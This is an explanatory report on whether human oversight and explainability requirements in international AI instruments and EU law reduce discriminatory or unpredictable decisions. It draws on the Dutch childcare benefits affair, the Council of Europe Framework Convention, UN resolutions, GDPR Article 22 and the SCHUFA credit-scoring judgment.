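# Human oversight and explainability requirements in international AI instruments, and whether they reduce discriminatory or unpredictable decisions

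## Why people ask for human oversight and explanations

Laws and international principles include human oversight and explainability as safeguards for AI systems that help to make decisions about people, for instance in hiring, credit, welfare, child protection or bail. Human oversight means any arrangement that lets a person monitor, correct, override or stop an AI system. Explainability is the degree to which people can learn, in terms they understand, why a system gave a particular output. Supporters expect both to make decisions less discriminatory and less erratic. The Dutch childcare benefits affair shows why they expect this, and also why the expectation is hard to test, because officials did review the files that a computer model had selected.

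### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Since 2005 the Dutch state has paid part of the childcare costs of parents who work or study. *De verwerking van de nationaliteit van aanvragers van kinderopvangtoeslag*, a July 2020 investigation by the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), puts the number of households receiving the benefit at about 583,000. The tax administration pays in advance and calculates the final entitlement later, so parents who received too much must repay the difference. The benefit covers up to 96% of costs for the poorest families and 33.3% for the richest, so poor families face the largest reclaims.

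In April 2013 a television programme reported that a criminal gang had used people from Bulgaria to collect Dutch benefits. Under political pressure, the tax administration finished, tested and launched a "risk classification model" over one holiday weekend at the end of that month, with advice from the consultancy Deloitte. The team leader later testified that nobody had written a functional design or carried out a data protection impact assessment. This account comes from the second of two parliamentary inquiries, the Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024).

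Staff supplied the model with past applications that officials had judged correct or incorrect. It compared each new application with those examples on several dozen indicators, such as the distance between home and nursery, and produced a risk score between 0 and 1. One indicator was Dutch citizenship, and not holding it raised the score. Low-scoring applications went through automatically, while the 100 highest-scoring ones each month went to an official for a manual check. The official could not see which indicators had produced a score, and the tax administration told the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens in writing that the member of staff handling a case did not know why the system had selected it.

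Parents knew even less. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that after selection, payments could stop and officials could ask for more evidence, but parents who asked what was wrong or missing often got no answer. A missing signature on a childcare contract was enough for the tax administration to reclaim everything it had paid. Parents whom officials had labelled as fraudsters and who owed more than €3,000 were automatically given a second label, "deliberate intent or gross negligence", which barred them from a personal repayment plan. When the inquiry's chairman presented its findings, he quoted one mother, Dulce Gonçalves Tavares, who had received a demand for €125,000 (van Nispen (2024), in *Speech Michiel van Nispen*).

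The Dutch cabinet resigned in January 2021. By June, 42,000 parents had come forward as victims, and 19,000 had received at least €30,000 in compensation. In November the data protection authority fined the finance minister €2.75 million for unlawfully using nationality data. According to The Parliament Magazine's *What can the EU learn from the Dutch algorithm scandal?*, the authority found municipalities, the police and other public bodies still using discriminatory algorithms throughout 2023. In March 2026 it was still writing to the finance ministry under "intensified supervision" of the tax administration (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, *Herbeoordeling privacyorganisatie van de Belastingdienst* (2026)).

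The model was probably responsible for a good deal less of this than popular accounts suggest. Amnesty International itself calls the model a small but important part of the affair. The House of Representatives' *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the first parliamentary inquiry, mostly blamed a law without a hardship clause, a team that stopped payments to all the clients of a suspect childcare organisation before anyone had looked at individual families, and courts that upheld full repayment for small errors until October 2019. The figure of 42,000 counts everyone who reported harm from the whole policy. It may be impossible to produce a separate figure for the model, since the 2024 committee could not reconstruct how the model had worked. The ministry handed over training data for only two years, and the model's inputs and results were missing.

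### Scores, decisions and the person in between

A model that scores people uses past cases to estimate how likely a new case is to have some property, here an incorrect application. The score has no effect until a rule or a person attaches a consequence to it. A solely automated decision is a decision about someone made without meaningful human involvement. A system gives decision support when it supplies a score, a ranking or a recommendation to a person, the reviewer, who then decides and can accept or change what the system recommends.

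The Dutch system included both solely automated decisions and decision support. It approved low-scoring applications automatically, and nobody complained about that. A high score was formally decision support, because an official had to judge the file. But Amnesty International describes the suspension of payments as the immediate effect of selection, so parents lost money before an official had reached any view, and it is questionable whether a human decided to suspend the payments.

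The answer matters legally because Article 22 of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, restricts solely automated decisions. In August 2025 the data protection authority asked the tax administration for a plan to test its selection tools against that article, among other rules, as the Ministerie van Financiën reported in *Reactie n.a.v. brief AP over geautomatiseerde selectie en het voorkomen van discriminatie* (2025). The status of machine selection followed by human review was still unresolved there twelve years after the model's launch.

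### Direct and indirect discrimination

Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as nationality, ethnicity or sex. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification. Neither requires intent. The UN Human Rights Committee's definition, which Amnesty International applies to the Dutch case, covers distinctions with the "purpose or effect" of impairing people's equal enjoyment of their rights.

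The citizenship indicator directly distinguished between applicants by citizenship. The tax administration argued that being non-Dutch could never produce a high score by itself, because an application had to score on several indicators at once. That is true, but citizenship could still determine whether a parent was checked. Suppose two applications differ only in citizenship, and the Dutch parent's scores 0.79 while the non-Dutch parent's scores 0.81. With a threshold of 0.8, which the tax administration said it used in principle, only the non-Dutch parent would be checked.

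A direct distinction can still be lawful if it has an objective justification, meaning that it is reasonable and proportionate to its aim. Nationality has a legitimate role in childcare benefit because foreigners must live in the country lawfully to qualify, and the test for lawful residence depends on nationality, differing for example between a German and a Brazilian. But the model contained no indicator for lawful residence. It only distinguished Dutch from non-Dutch people, which does not determine whether someone is entitled to the benefit. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens concluded that a less intrusive method was available, that there was no objective justification, and that the processing was discriminatory. Amnesty International goes further and calls it racial profiling.

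A different selection rule illustrates the indirect kind of disadvantage. Officials had borrowed it from the enforcement of VAT, and it picked out anyone whose benefits came to more than €20,000 a year. Nothing in it refers to nationality, income or family. But the largest childcare benefits go to the parents with the lowest incomes, so the rule sent the poorest families for checks. The Tweede Kamer committee published the profile of the people at the top of this selection:

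| Characteristic | Top of the selection | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|
| Family income under €20,000 | 82.3% | 7.3% |
| Single | 86.9% | 14.0% |
| No Dutch nationality | 21.2% | 4.5% |

Gaps like these do not prove unlawful discrimination, since the rule may be justifiable. In 2021, the state secretary for finance argued that a similar pattern in the model's output was partly explained by the link between low income and high benefits, but could not rule out bias. Formulas can measure such gaps, but they do not show whether the rule is justified.

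### How bias enters

Bias can enter through the data. In this case the indicators came from staff's working experience, and the 2024 committee found that nobody had tested beforehand whether they predicted anything. Some indicators were proxies, features that look neutral but track a protected characteristic. One was the age of an applicant's citizen service number. A number issued long after its holder's birth suggests that the holder immigrated, so this indicator carried information about migration background. Deleting a question about citizenship has little effect if a proxy like this remains.

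A model's target, which is what it learns to predict, can be wrong even when the data are good. The designers wanted to find applications likely to contain errors, so that parents would not run up large debts, but the tax administration then used the scores to look for fraud. A single mother with irregular hours may well be more likely to make mistakes on a form, but that is not evidence of dishonesty. Because the rules punished small mistakes so heavily, accurately predicting errors also meant predicting who would face ruinous repayment demands.

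Bias also depends on how a model is used. The tax administration passed risk scores to its anti-fraud teams and used them to choose addresses for visits by joint inspection teams. The same groups came up for checks repeatedly. This can create a feedback loop in which officials find more errors among the people they check most, those errors become training examples, and the next version of the model gives similar people higher scores. The Tweede Kamer committee saw such a loop here, but the surviving files do not show how far training examples shaped the scores, and Deloitte had warned in 2016 that the tax administration was not retraining the model regularly.

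### Three meanings of "unpredictable"

Critics of automated decisions often call them unpredictable, and they may mean quite different things by it.

"Unpredictable" can mean inconsistent, so that equivalent cases, or the same case run twice, get different results. The design of the Dutch model made this possible. If officials check the 100 highest scores each month, an application with a middling score may escape a check in a busy month and get one in a quiet month, depending on who else applied. Updates to the model had a similar effect. By October 2018 it no longer used the citizenship indicator, because retraining showed that the indicator no longer helped prediction (the tax administration did not remove it for being discriminatory). The same form from the same non-Dutch parent could therefore score differently in May and in October.

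"Unpredictable" can also mean that a system fails without warning on unusual cases. A model learns from the cases it has seen. A nurse on night shifts, for example, might use a nursery beside a distant hospital for very long hours. Her application is correct, but it may resemble the incorrect ones in the training data, and nothing about its score would show that her case is unusual. Rules written by people can fail in this way too. During the drafting of the benefits law, an advisory body recommended a hardship clause for extreme cases. The cabinet declined, in effect because exceptions would disrupt a benefits service that had to run like a machine.

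People also call a decision unpredictable when the person it affects could not have seen it coming. Gonçalves Tavares told the inquiry that everything stopped at once, with no explanation and no telephone call. It is clearer to call such a decision "unforeseeable" and keep "unpredictable" for inconsistency and failure without warning, because the remedies differ. The €20,000 rule was consistent, but parents had no way of knowing about it, and publishing it would have solved that problem. Publication would not help with a system that gives two answers to the same question, which someone has to check by running test cases.

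### What people hope a reviewer and an explanation will do

People ask for human oversight because they hope a person will catch the system's errors. A reviewer can phone the parent, notice circumstances that no indicator records, and recognise when a missing signature is just a mistake. The Dutch officials could approve or correct an application, and their instructions allowed them to contact the applicant, but they had no explanation of why they had been given the file to review. Their organisation also had a financial reason to find fault, because from 2013 the benefits service received €25 million for extra checks and had to recover that sum every year by reducing incorrect awards.

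So the affair does not settle whether human reviewers help. Supporters of human review can say that these reviewers lacked the information they needed. Sceptics can answer that even informed reviewers may accept a system's advice without enough checking, a tendency known as automation bias, and that officials in this affair also discriminated without using the model. After a fraud signal about 120 to 150 Ghanaian nationals, staff investigated all 6,047 applicants with that nationality. Staff with that outlook seem unlikely to have corrected a score for relying on citizenship.

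People ask for explanations in the hope that someone who sees the reasons for a decision will notice errors and be able to act on them. An official who saw "not a Dutch citizen" on a list of factors might have objected. A parent who learned that a signature was missing could have supplied it. Instead, the data protection authority exposed the nationality indicator by going to the tax administration's offices and demanding the scorecards that showed each indicator's weight. When the authority had asked earlier, the tax administration replied in a July 2017 letter that it did not use nationality to select applicants for extra checks. In April 2019 the head of the benefits service conceded that its statements had been incorrect or incomplete. An explanation helps people find errors only if it is faithful, meaning that it names the factors that really determined the output.

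### Reasons that do not depend on fewer errors

Some people would want a human involved even if the machine made fewer mistakes, partly for reasons of dignity. A person who stands to lose an income should be able to put her case to someone who can understand it, rather than be treated only as an example of a type. The members of the 2024 inquiry said they took part because of the violation of human dignity. Amnesty International's *Amnesty report finds automated risk profiling systems breach human rights* makes the same complaint about Robodebt, an Australian scheme that indiscriminately issued erroneous debts to welfare recipients.

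Another reason is that somebody should have to answer for a decision, and a model cannot resign, apologise or appear before a committee. The House of Representatives inquiry found that none of the country's leading politicians and officials had taken responsibility for the affair as a whole, and it heard that one of the excuses was the spread of duties across several ministries. This happened in a bureaucracy staffed by people, which suggests that human involvement is not enough unless it is clear who answers for what.

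The argument from legitimacy concerns the state's right to exercise power over people. The same inquiry considered it a basic principle of the rule of law that those who make and apply rules should take account of individual interests and circumstances as far as possible. On this view, a correct refusal can still be wrongly made if nobody weighed the applicant's situation or gave reasons the applicant could dispute.

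None of these arguments depends on human review lowering the error rate, so experiments on error rates cannot refute them. But if experiments show that reviewers make decisions less accurate, then some applicants will wrongly lose money for the sake of a human hearing, and anyone who defends the hearing has to explain why that is acceptable. The arguments also require more than an official's signature, because an official who confirms a score without knowing the reasons for it, and without time to read the file, cannot give the applicant a hearing or properly answer for the result.

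## What international texts on AI require

The Dutch officials who checked childcare benefit claims did not know why a model had selected a file, and parents could not find out what was wrong with their applications. Since 2019 governments have agreed on a series of texts that address both problems, at least in general terms. Most are soft law, meaning principles or resolutions that states endorse but that do not legally bind them. The first treaty specifically on AI had not entered into force as of December 2026.

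### How to read them

Most international texts on AI set duties for states, while a few set standards for the organisations that build or use AI. A parent in a dispute with a tax office, for example, can make little use of a state's duty until a legislature or court has turned it into national law.

International texts on AI differ in legal force. UN resolutions begin with a preamble that gives background and motives, followed by numbered operative paragraphs in which states call for action. Neither part is legally binding, but the operative paragraphs carry more political weight. A treaty binds only the states that have ratified it, or formally consented to it, and only after enough of them have done so for it to enter into force. Signing a treaty mostly signals an intention to ratify it. The wording of a duty also affects its force, and a duty to "ensure" something is stronger than a duty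 to "promote" it.

It helps to check which decisions an oversight or explanation requirement covers. In the Dutch case, an official formally judged every selected file, so a rule limited to solely automated decisions might not have applied, while a rule on decisions that AI supports would have. A text may prohibit discriminatory results, recommend measures that could prevent them, or only list discrimination as a risk. Provisions on reliability are usually separate and often less detailed.

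Five bodies produced the texts in the table. The OECD is an organisation of 38 mostly rich countries, and UNESCO is the UN agency for education, science and culture. The UN General Assembly includes all 193 UN member states, while the Human Rights Council has 47 elected members. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the European Union.

| Text | Addressed to | Force | Oversight and explanation | Discrimination and reliability |
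|---|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Principles (2019, revised 2024) | Organisations and people that build or run AI; governments | Soft law | Capacity for human oversight; factors behind an output "where feasible and useful" | Non-discrimination and fairness; robust systems that people can override |
| UNESCO Recommendation (2021) | Member states; those who build or use AI | Soft law | Reasons for decisions that affect rights; a member of staff who can correct them | "All reasonable efforts" to avoid biased outcomes; safety |
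| Human Rights Council resolution 53/29 (2023) | Mainly states | Soft law | Human oversight; "adequate explainability" | Named groups at risk; audits of training data; safety |
| General Assembly resolution 78/265 (2024) | States and, "where applicable", others | Soft law | Notice, explanation, review of automated decisions | Discrimination as a risk; predictability and reliability |
| Global Digital Compact (2024) | Mainly states | Soft law | Transparency and "robust human oversight" | General human rights commitments |
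| Human Rights Council resolution 63/15 (2026) | Mainly states | Soft law | "Meaningful human oversight" and explainability, in the preamble | Discrimination, including through profiling |
| Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI (2024) | States and the EU, once they ratify | Treaty, not in force in December 2026 | Articles 8, 14 and 15 | Articles 10, 12 and 16 |
| Modernised Convention 108 (2018) | Ratifying states, which must give individuals rights | Treaty | Article 9: a say in solely automated decisions; the reasoning behind results | Article 6: safeguards for sensitive data |

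### The OECD and UNESCO texts

The OECD's principles apply to "AI actors", the organisations and individuals with an active role in a system's life cycle, so they cover a bank or a benefits office as well as a software company. AI actors should respect non-discrimination, equality and fairness, and should put safeguards in place for this purpose. The 2019 text gave "capacity for human determination" as its example of a safeguard. In 2024 the OECD replaced this with "capacity for human agency and oversight" and added that safeguards should address the risks of using a system outside its intended purpose. The Dutch tax administration faced such a risk when it used its error scores to look for fraud.

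The words "to this end" present human oversight as a means of achieving fairness. The principles, which fill only a few pages, contain no evidence for this causal claim.

The 2024 revision also qualified the provision on explanations. Under the 2019 version, people adversely affected by a system should be able to challenge its outcome using plain information about the factors and logic behind it. AI actors are now expected to provide this information only "where feasible and useful", although under a separate clause they should still give people enough information to challenge an output. A company whose model is hard to interpret could argue that listing the factors was not feasible. On reliability, systems should function appropriately in normal use, foreseeable misuse and adverse conditions, and people should be able to override, repair or shut down a system that risks causing undue harm.

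UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence has much wider backing. *A Role for the Human Rights Council*, from Luxembourg's Permanent Mission in Geneva, reports that all 193 member states adopted it by acclamation in November 2021. States apply it voluntarily. Of the soft-law texts, it is the most specific about what an affected person should get. People should know when an algorithm has informed a decision about them, have access to the reasons if the decision affects their rights, and be able to make their case to a designated staff member who can review and correct the decision. With these three protections, a Dutch parent would have learned about a missing signature and had someone to send it to.

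UNESCO's notion of human oversight is fairly loose. A human should make the final determination when a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. In other cases, people may cede control to a system "in limited contexts", provided that a person or legal entity remains responsible. Oversight can also include the public. A benefits office could satisfy much of this by naming an accountable director, without anyone looking at individual files.

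### The UN resolutions

Of the UN texts, Human Rights Council resolution 53/29, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2023), fits the Dutch facts best. In it, states agreed to pay particular attention to discrimination on grounds that include nationality, and to people at greater risk, including the "economically disadvantaged". The citizenship indicator falls under the first category, and the €20,000 rule, which picked out the poorest families, falls under the second. The resolution also promotes "adequate explainability of artificial intelligence-supported decisions", taking into account the level of risk to human rights. Because it says "supported", it includes decisions that an official makes with a score on the screen.

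Unlike the OECD principles, the resolution deals with human oversight and discrimination in separate paragraphs. Oversight appears in a paragraph on preventing harm in general, alongside impact assessments, remedies and legal responsibility. The next paragraph concerns discrimination and calls for training data that are "accurate, relevant and representative and audited against encoded bias". The UN Human Rights Council therefore recommended both oversight and non-discrimination without presenting oversight as the way to achieve non-discrimination. The Council adopted another resolution, *New and emerging digital technologies and human rights* (2025), number 59/11, without a vote.

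The UN General Assembly adopted resolution 78/265, a nonbinding text, in March 2024. Alper (2024) reported in *UN General Assembly adopts first global resolution on artificial intelligence* that the United States had proposed it, that China and more than 120 other states had co-sponsored it, and that adoption was unanimous. One paragraph addresses unpredictable decisions by encouraging states to promote "transparency, predictability, reliability and understandability" in systems that make or support decisions, through measures including notice, explanation and human oversight. Its examples of oversight are review of automated decisions, a human alternative "or" effective redress. Because of the "or", a state could offer compensation after the event without any prior review.

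The same resolution calls on states to stop using systems that are "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law". Its preamble, part of which the South Centre (2024) reproduces, lists discrimination, stronger structural biases and accidents among the risks of badly governed AI. In Derechos Digitales' *Joint Civil Society Statement UN General Assembly Resolution on AI*, civil society groups regretted that the resolution dwelt on AI's contribution to economic, social and environmental goals and mentioned human rights only briefly.

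In September 2024, UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation annexed to the Pact for the Future. It commits them to promoting transparency, accountability and "robust human oversight" of AI systems, but does not address how to explain individual decisions. Its more tangible result was a plan for a scientific panel and a regular Global Dialogue on AI governance.

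On 6 October 2026 the Human Rights Council adopted resolution 63/15, again without a vote. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*, Yuval Shany, a professor of international law, describes it as the Council's first detailed resolution solely on the human rights effects of AI. Under its 23 operative paragraphs, states must consider human rights when they write their own AI rules and take appropriate measures against negative effects, with allowance for national contexts and capacities. The resolution's best-known phrase, that "human dignity and human agency should remain central" to the design, use and governance of AI, is in the preamble, as are the references to explainability and "meaningful human oversight" that Shany quotes.

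*IA : le Conseil des droits de l'homme alerte sur les risques humains* (2026), a news agency report published by La Télé, makes the resolution sound much tougher. It paraphrases the resolution as requiring a human to check every decision in which AI plays a part. That would go further than any other text in the table and would cover millions of routine benefit approvals that nobody has complained about. Because the report is a journalist's summary, it is not a sound basis for a compliance policy without the wording of the operative paragraph.

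Shany welcomes the resolution but concludes that it "falls short in several ways". He had set a higher standard a year earlier in *The Need for and Feasibility of an International AI Bill* (Shany, 2025), a white paper on an international bill of human rights for AI. In *HRC63* (International Service for Human Rights, 2026), civil society organisations approved of the attention to economic and social rights, which include social security, but wanted stronger language on how AI amplifies harm to historically marginalised groups, and more on surveillance.

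### The Framework Convention, article by article

The Council of Europe opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy and the Rule of Law for signature in September 2024. Most of its articles begin with "Each Party shall adopt or maintain measures", so a government that already has suitable legislation can comply with them without changing its laws.

Article 8 requires "adequate transparency and oversight requirements tailored to the specific contexts and risks", but does not specify that the oversight must be human. The treaty's non-binding explanatory report lists audits, certification schemes and tools for detecting bias among the possible forms of oversight. A state could therefore comply with Article 8 without arranging for anyone to review individual decisions. The article does not mention explainability either, though the explanatory report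 describes it as one aspect of transparency.

Under Article 10, parties must take measures "with a view to ensuring" that AI activities respect equality and the prohibition of discrimination, as existing international and domestic law define it. They also undertake measures to overcome inequalities and achieve fair outcomes, in line with their existing obligations. The article thus extends existing discrimination law to AI without adding a new definition or specifying how large a gap between groups may be.

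Article 12, on reliability, is the weakest of the group, and it would be hard to show that any government had broken it. Parties must take, "as appropriate", measures to "promote" reliable systems and trust in their outputs. These measures "could include" quality and security requirements.

Article 14 would have been more useful to the Dutch parents. It requires accessible and effective remedies for human rights violations, to the extent that a state's other international obligations already call for them. For systems that can significantly affect human rights, parties must ensure that relevant information is documented and given to authorised bodies and, where appropriate, to the people affected. The information must be sufficient for those people to contest decisions "made or substantially informed by" the system, which includes decisions by a human reviewer who follows the system's score.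 The practical test of an explanation is therefore whether the recipient could use it to dispute the result. People must also be able to complain to a competent authority.

Under Article 15 of the Convention, parties "shall ensure" effective procedural guarantees wherever a system significantly affects the enjoyment of human rights. The Convention comes closest to requiring human review in its explanatory report, which gives review before or after the decision as an example of such a guarantee. Article 15 also contains a weaker duty to tell people when they are dealing with a machine.

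Article 16, on risk management, requires parties to have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights. They must repeat this throughout a system's life, monitor for harm and keep records. Where appropriate, they must require tests before first use and after significant changes. The Dutch tax administration, which had no impact assessment and incomplete records, would have failed several of these requirements. The Council of Europe has published a voluntary assessment method, HUDERIA, to help with this article. Article 16 also requires each party to consider whether some uses need a moratorium or a ban.

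These requirements apply in full to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For other private actors, such as a bank that scores its own customers, Article 3 lets each party either apply the Convention's principles and obligations or take "other appropriate measures", and the party must declare which. Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, the Dutch government's register entry for the treaty, lists the declarations so far. Norway will apply the full set of obligations to private actors, and the EU will do so through its AI Act. Ukraine chose other appropriate measures, without listing them. Other parties can wait until ratification to declare.

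The Convention does not cover national defence. Parties also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, although those activities must still comply with international human rights law. According to the explanatory report, the Convention does cover ordinary policing unless national security is at stake. This boundary could matter for systems that screen visa applicants or travellers, because the government that runs the system will usually decide whether it serves national security.

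The Convention relies on reports for enforcement and creates no court of its own. Each party must report on its measures to a conference of all the parties within two years of joining and periodically after that. It must also set up effective domestic oversight mechanisms.

### The Convention's status in December 2026

Five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe member states, must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. Once they have, it takes effect on the first day of the month following a three-month waiting period. The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). The EU counts towards the five but not the three, because it is not a member of the Council of Europe.

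The Convention needed its fifth ratification by the end of August 2026 to be in force that December, but on 23 October the Dutch register still listed only the EU's. The register's change log, Overheid.nl's *Kaderverdrag van de Raad van Europa over artificiële intelligentie en de mensenrechten*, shows that since early 2025 entries have lagged behind events by between four days and about a month. Four further ratifications by the end of August would almost certainly have appeared by late October. So the Convention was not in force in December 2026, and the commercial websites that give a 2025 date for its entry into force are wrong.

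The Council of Europe (2026) calls the Convention the first legally binding international treaty of its kind in its notice of Albania's signature, the twenty-first. "Legally binding" describes the type of instrument and does not mean that the 21 signatories, who include the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan and Canada, already have to comply with its articles. Fifteen signatories are Council of Europe members, and the three ratifications still needed from members will probably have to come from these fifteen. No EU country has signed separately.

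### An older right to know the reasoning

Convention 108 is the Council of Europe's 1981 data protection treaty. A 2018 protocol modernises it and adds two relevant rights in Article 9. Unlike most of the Framework Convention, this article sets out what "every individual" is entitled to.

One right is not to be subject to a significant decision based solely on automated processing "without having his or her views taken into consideration". This is a right to a hearing, with no rule on how much weight the views must carry. It does not apply if a law authorises the decision and provides suitable safeguards, which is a large exception for public bodies such as tax offices. The GDPR has a related rule with different conditions.

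The other right is not limited to solely automated decisions. People can obtain, on request, "knowledge of the reasoning underlying data processing" when someone applies the results to them. The explanatory report gives the example of credit scoring, where applicants should learn the logic that led to a "yes" or "no", not just the answer. A Dutch parent could have used this right to ask why the tax administration had picked out her file, even though an official took the final decision. But Article 9 does not oblige an organisation to explain itself before anyone asks, and a parent who has never heard of the model is unlikely to ask.

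The protocol needs ratification by 38 parties to the original treaty, and in early 2025 it was still several short. Anyone relying on Article 9 should check the Council of Europe treaty office's current list and confirm that the country concerned has ratified the 2018 protocol as well as the 1981 treaty.

### What states disagree about

Adoption without a vote can hide states' reservations. When the Council adopted resolution 53/29, China and India dissociated themselves from the consensus but did not demand a vote, according to Manila Bulletin's *UN rights council calls for AI transparency*. China's representative objected to "controversial content".

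The UN held the first Global Dialogue on AI governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), by Ayalew, Bello y Villarino and Johns in EJIL: Talk!, compares the official statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay asked for human-centric AI grounded in international human rights law. The statement by China and the Group of 77, a large coalition of developing countries, contained no reference to human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did those of Türkiye and Japan. Access to the technology was the one recurring theme, and the three scholars consider it a more promising basis for commitments than human rights.

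Their conclusion that a human rights approach "divides jurisdictions" seems right, but silence in a short speech is weak evidence of opposition. Japan had signed the Framework Convention the year before. Uruguay belongs to the Group of 77, as do Brazil, Morocco and Singapore, which co-sponsored resolution 53/29. A more cautious reading is that many governments are concerned first with who can build and use AI, and give safeguards for individual decisions lower priority. A country with few data centres may see explaining credit scores as a less pressing issue.

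States also disagree about where to hold the discussion. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) reports that in late November 2026 a General Assembly committee voted 79 to 57 for a Russian draft on the UN's role in discussing non-military AI for development. The EU complained that the draft was an attempt to influence a separate UN process before talks there had begun, and the United States that it favoured particular technologies. Canada, also speaking for Australia and New Zealand, described its objections as mainly procedural. Nobody in the report disputed the value of human oversight, a phrase states accept readily, perhaps because it commits them to little.

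### What the vague terms leave open

The preamble to resolution 63/15 gives no test for "meaningful" human oversight, and none of the other soft-law texts states how much time, information or authority a reviewer needs. For example, two benefits offices using the same risk model could both claim human oversight. In one, an official sees the factors behind each score, has half an hour per file and can clear an applicant without asking a superior. In the other, an official sees only the score, has two minutes per file and must justify every departure from the score in writing. Most people would call only the first arrangement meaningful.

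Whether an explanation is adequate depends on who is judging it. A list of weighted indicators may satisfy an auditor but baffle a parent. Being told "your contract lacks a signature" helps the parent, but it would not have revealed the citizenship indicator to anyone. Resolution 53/29 sensibly ties adequacy to the level of risk, but it has no scale of risks and does not specify what a high-risk decision requires. The test in Article 14 of the Framework Convention is whether people have enough information to contest the decision, which is the most concrete standard in any of these texts.

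By contrast, "as appropriate" leaves the duty itself to the judgement of whoever must carry it out, which in Article 12 of the Convention is the state. Under the OECD principles it is often the company or public body that runs the system, which has an interest in finding that cheap measures are appropriate.

There is a reasonable case for this open wording. Around 190 governments with different courts and administrations would not agree on a minimum number of minutes per file, and a figure that worked for bail hearings would not suit parking permits. Open wording can also outlast a particular generation of technology, and national lawmakers can fill it in. UN experts already see states increasingly moving from voluntary guidelines to binding legislation, according to a report summarised in ReliefWeb's *Procurement and deployment of artificial intelligence must be aligned with human rights*.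 But the UN's human rights office concludes, in a report summarised by the University of Padova Human Rights Centre, that states' obligations on AI have received comparatively little attention and urgently need clarification.

The largest gap in the eight texts concerns results. None contains a measure of discrimination, a limit on how far outcomes may differ between groups, or an acceptable rate of inconsistent decisions. An agency could appoint reviewers, publish explanations, open a complaints desk and file its reports on time while still wrongly refusing non-citizens more often than citizens. It would not find out unless it had separately decided what to count.

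## Which decisions European Union law covers and what it demands of reviewers

Unlike most international texts on AI, EU regulations give individuals rules they can rely on in court. They apply directly in every member state, and authorities can fine organisations that break them. Two of them contain rules on human oversight. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018, and its rule on solely automated decisions has already led to judgments and fines. The AI Act of 2024 specifies in much more detail what a reviewer must be able to do, but those rules will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

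### The Article 22 test

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people a "right not to be subject to" certain automated decisions. This sounds as if somebody has to object first. But according to the leading judgment on the article, the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), it is a prohibition in principle, which an organisation can infringe even if nobody complains. (The CJEU is the Court of Justice of the European Union.) Applying the article means answering five questions in order:

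1. Is there a decision? The GDPR does not define the word, and the CJEU interprets it broadly enough to include a calculated score.
2. Is it based solely on automated processing? This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as reliability or performance at work. Meaningful human involvement takes a decision outside the article.
3. Does it have legal effects, or affect the person in a similarly significant way? The GDPR's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.
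4. Does an exception apply? The decision must be necessary for a contract with the person, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent.
5. Are the safeguards in place? Where the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a view and contest the decision. Where it relies on a law, that law must lay down suitable safeguards.

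Article 22 does not apply to a decision if a human reviewer is really involved before it is made. When an automated decision is allowed under the contract or consent exception, the person affected can ask for human review afterwards.

Stricter conditions apply to decisions based on "special categories" of data, such as ethnic origin, religion or health. Nationality is not on that list, so the Dutch citizenship indicator would not have triggered these conditions by itself. The CJEU held that, under the article, a national law authorising automated decisions must oblige organisations to minimise errors and prevent discriminatory effects, as well as giving people access to a human.

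### A credit score can be a decision

SCHUFA is a German company that sells information about people's creditworthiness, including scores for how likely they are to repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her the data it held on her and to delete entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but it withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

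The data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected her complaint in 2020. She appealed to a court in Wiesbaden, which asked the CJEU whether producing a score could itself be a solely automated decision. This was the CJEU's first opportunity to interpret Article 22, according to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023).

The CJEU answered that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's calculation was automated profiling. On the score's effect, the Wiesbaden court had found that banks almost always refused a loan when the applicant's score was insufficient. The judges were also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to tell OQ, the applicant, about the logic behind her score, and the bank could not tell her because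 it generally would not know.

Scoring of this kind is therefore unlawful unless an exception applies. The Wiesbaden court doubted that German law provided an exception, because the law regulated the use of scores but not their calculation. The CJEU sent the case back for the Wiesbaden court to decide. The CJEU's interpretation of Article 22 also binds other national courts that face a similar issue.

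The judgment means that a bank employee's signature on a refusal letter does not settle whether a person made the decision. That depends on how much the score determines the outcome. Suppose 1,000 applicants fall below a bank's cut-off. If staff refuse 980 of them, the score is plainly decisive, but if they refuse 600 after looking at each file, the bank has a decent argument that people are deciding. The CJEU gave no threshold between the two, and a bank that does not record how often its staff depart from the score cannot tell which case it is closer to.

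It is less clear how the ruling applies when one organisation both calculates the score and makes the decision, as the Dutch tax administration did. The CJEU stressed that OQ's case involved three parties and that this could leave a gap in protection. But its reasoning that a score is a decision when it plays a "determining role" seems to fit a system in which selection by the model immediately stopped a family's payments.

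### When a reviewer is only a formality

Under guidelines that the EU's data protection authorities last revised in 2018, human involvement must be more than symbolic, and the person involved must have the authority and competence to change the decision, according to *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023). The Dutch authority went a little further in a March 2025 draft, which PPC Land describes in *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*. Under the draft, reviewers need real authority to overrule the system and must use it when a case warrants it.

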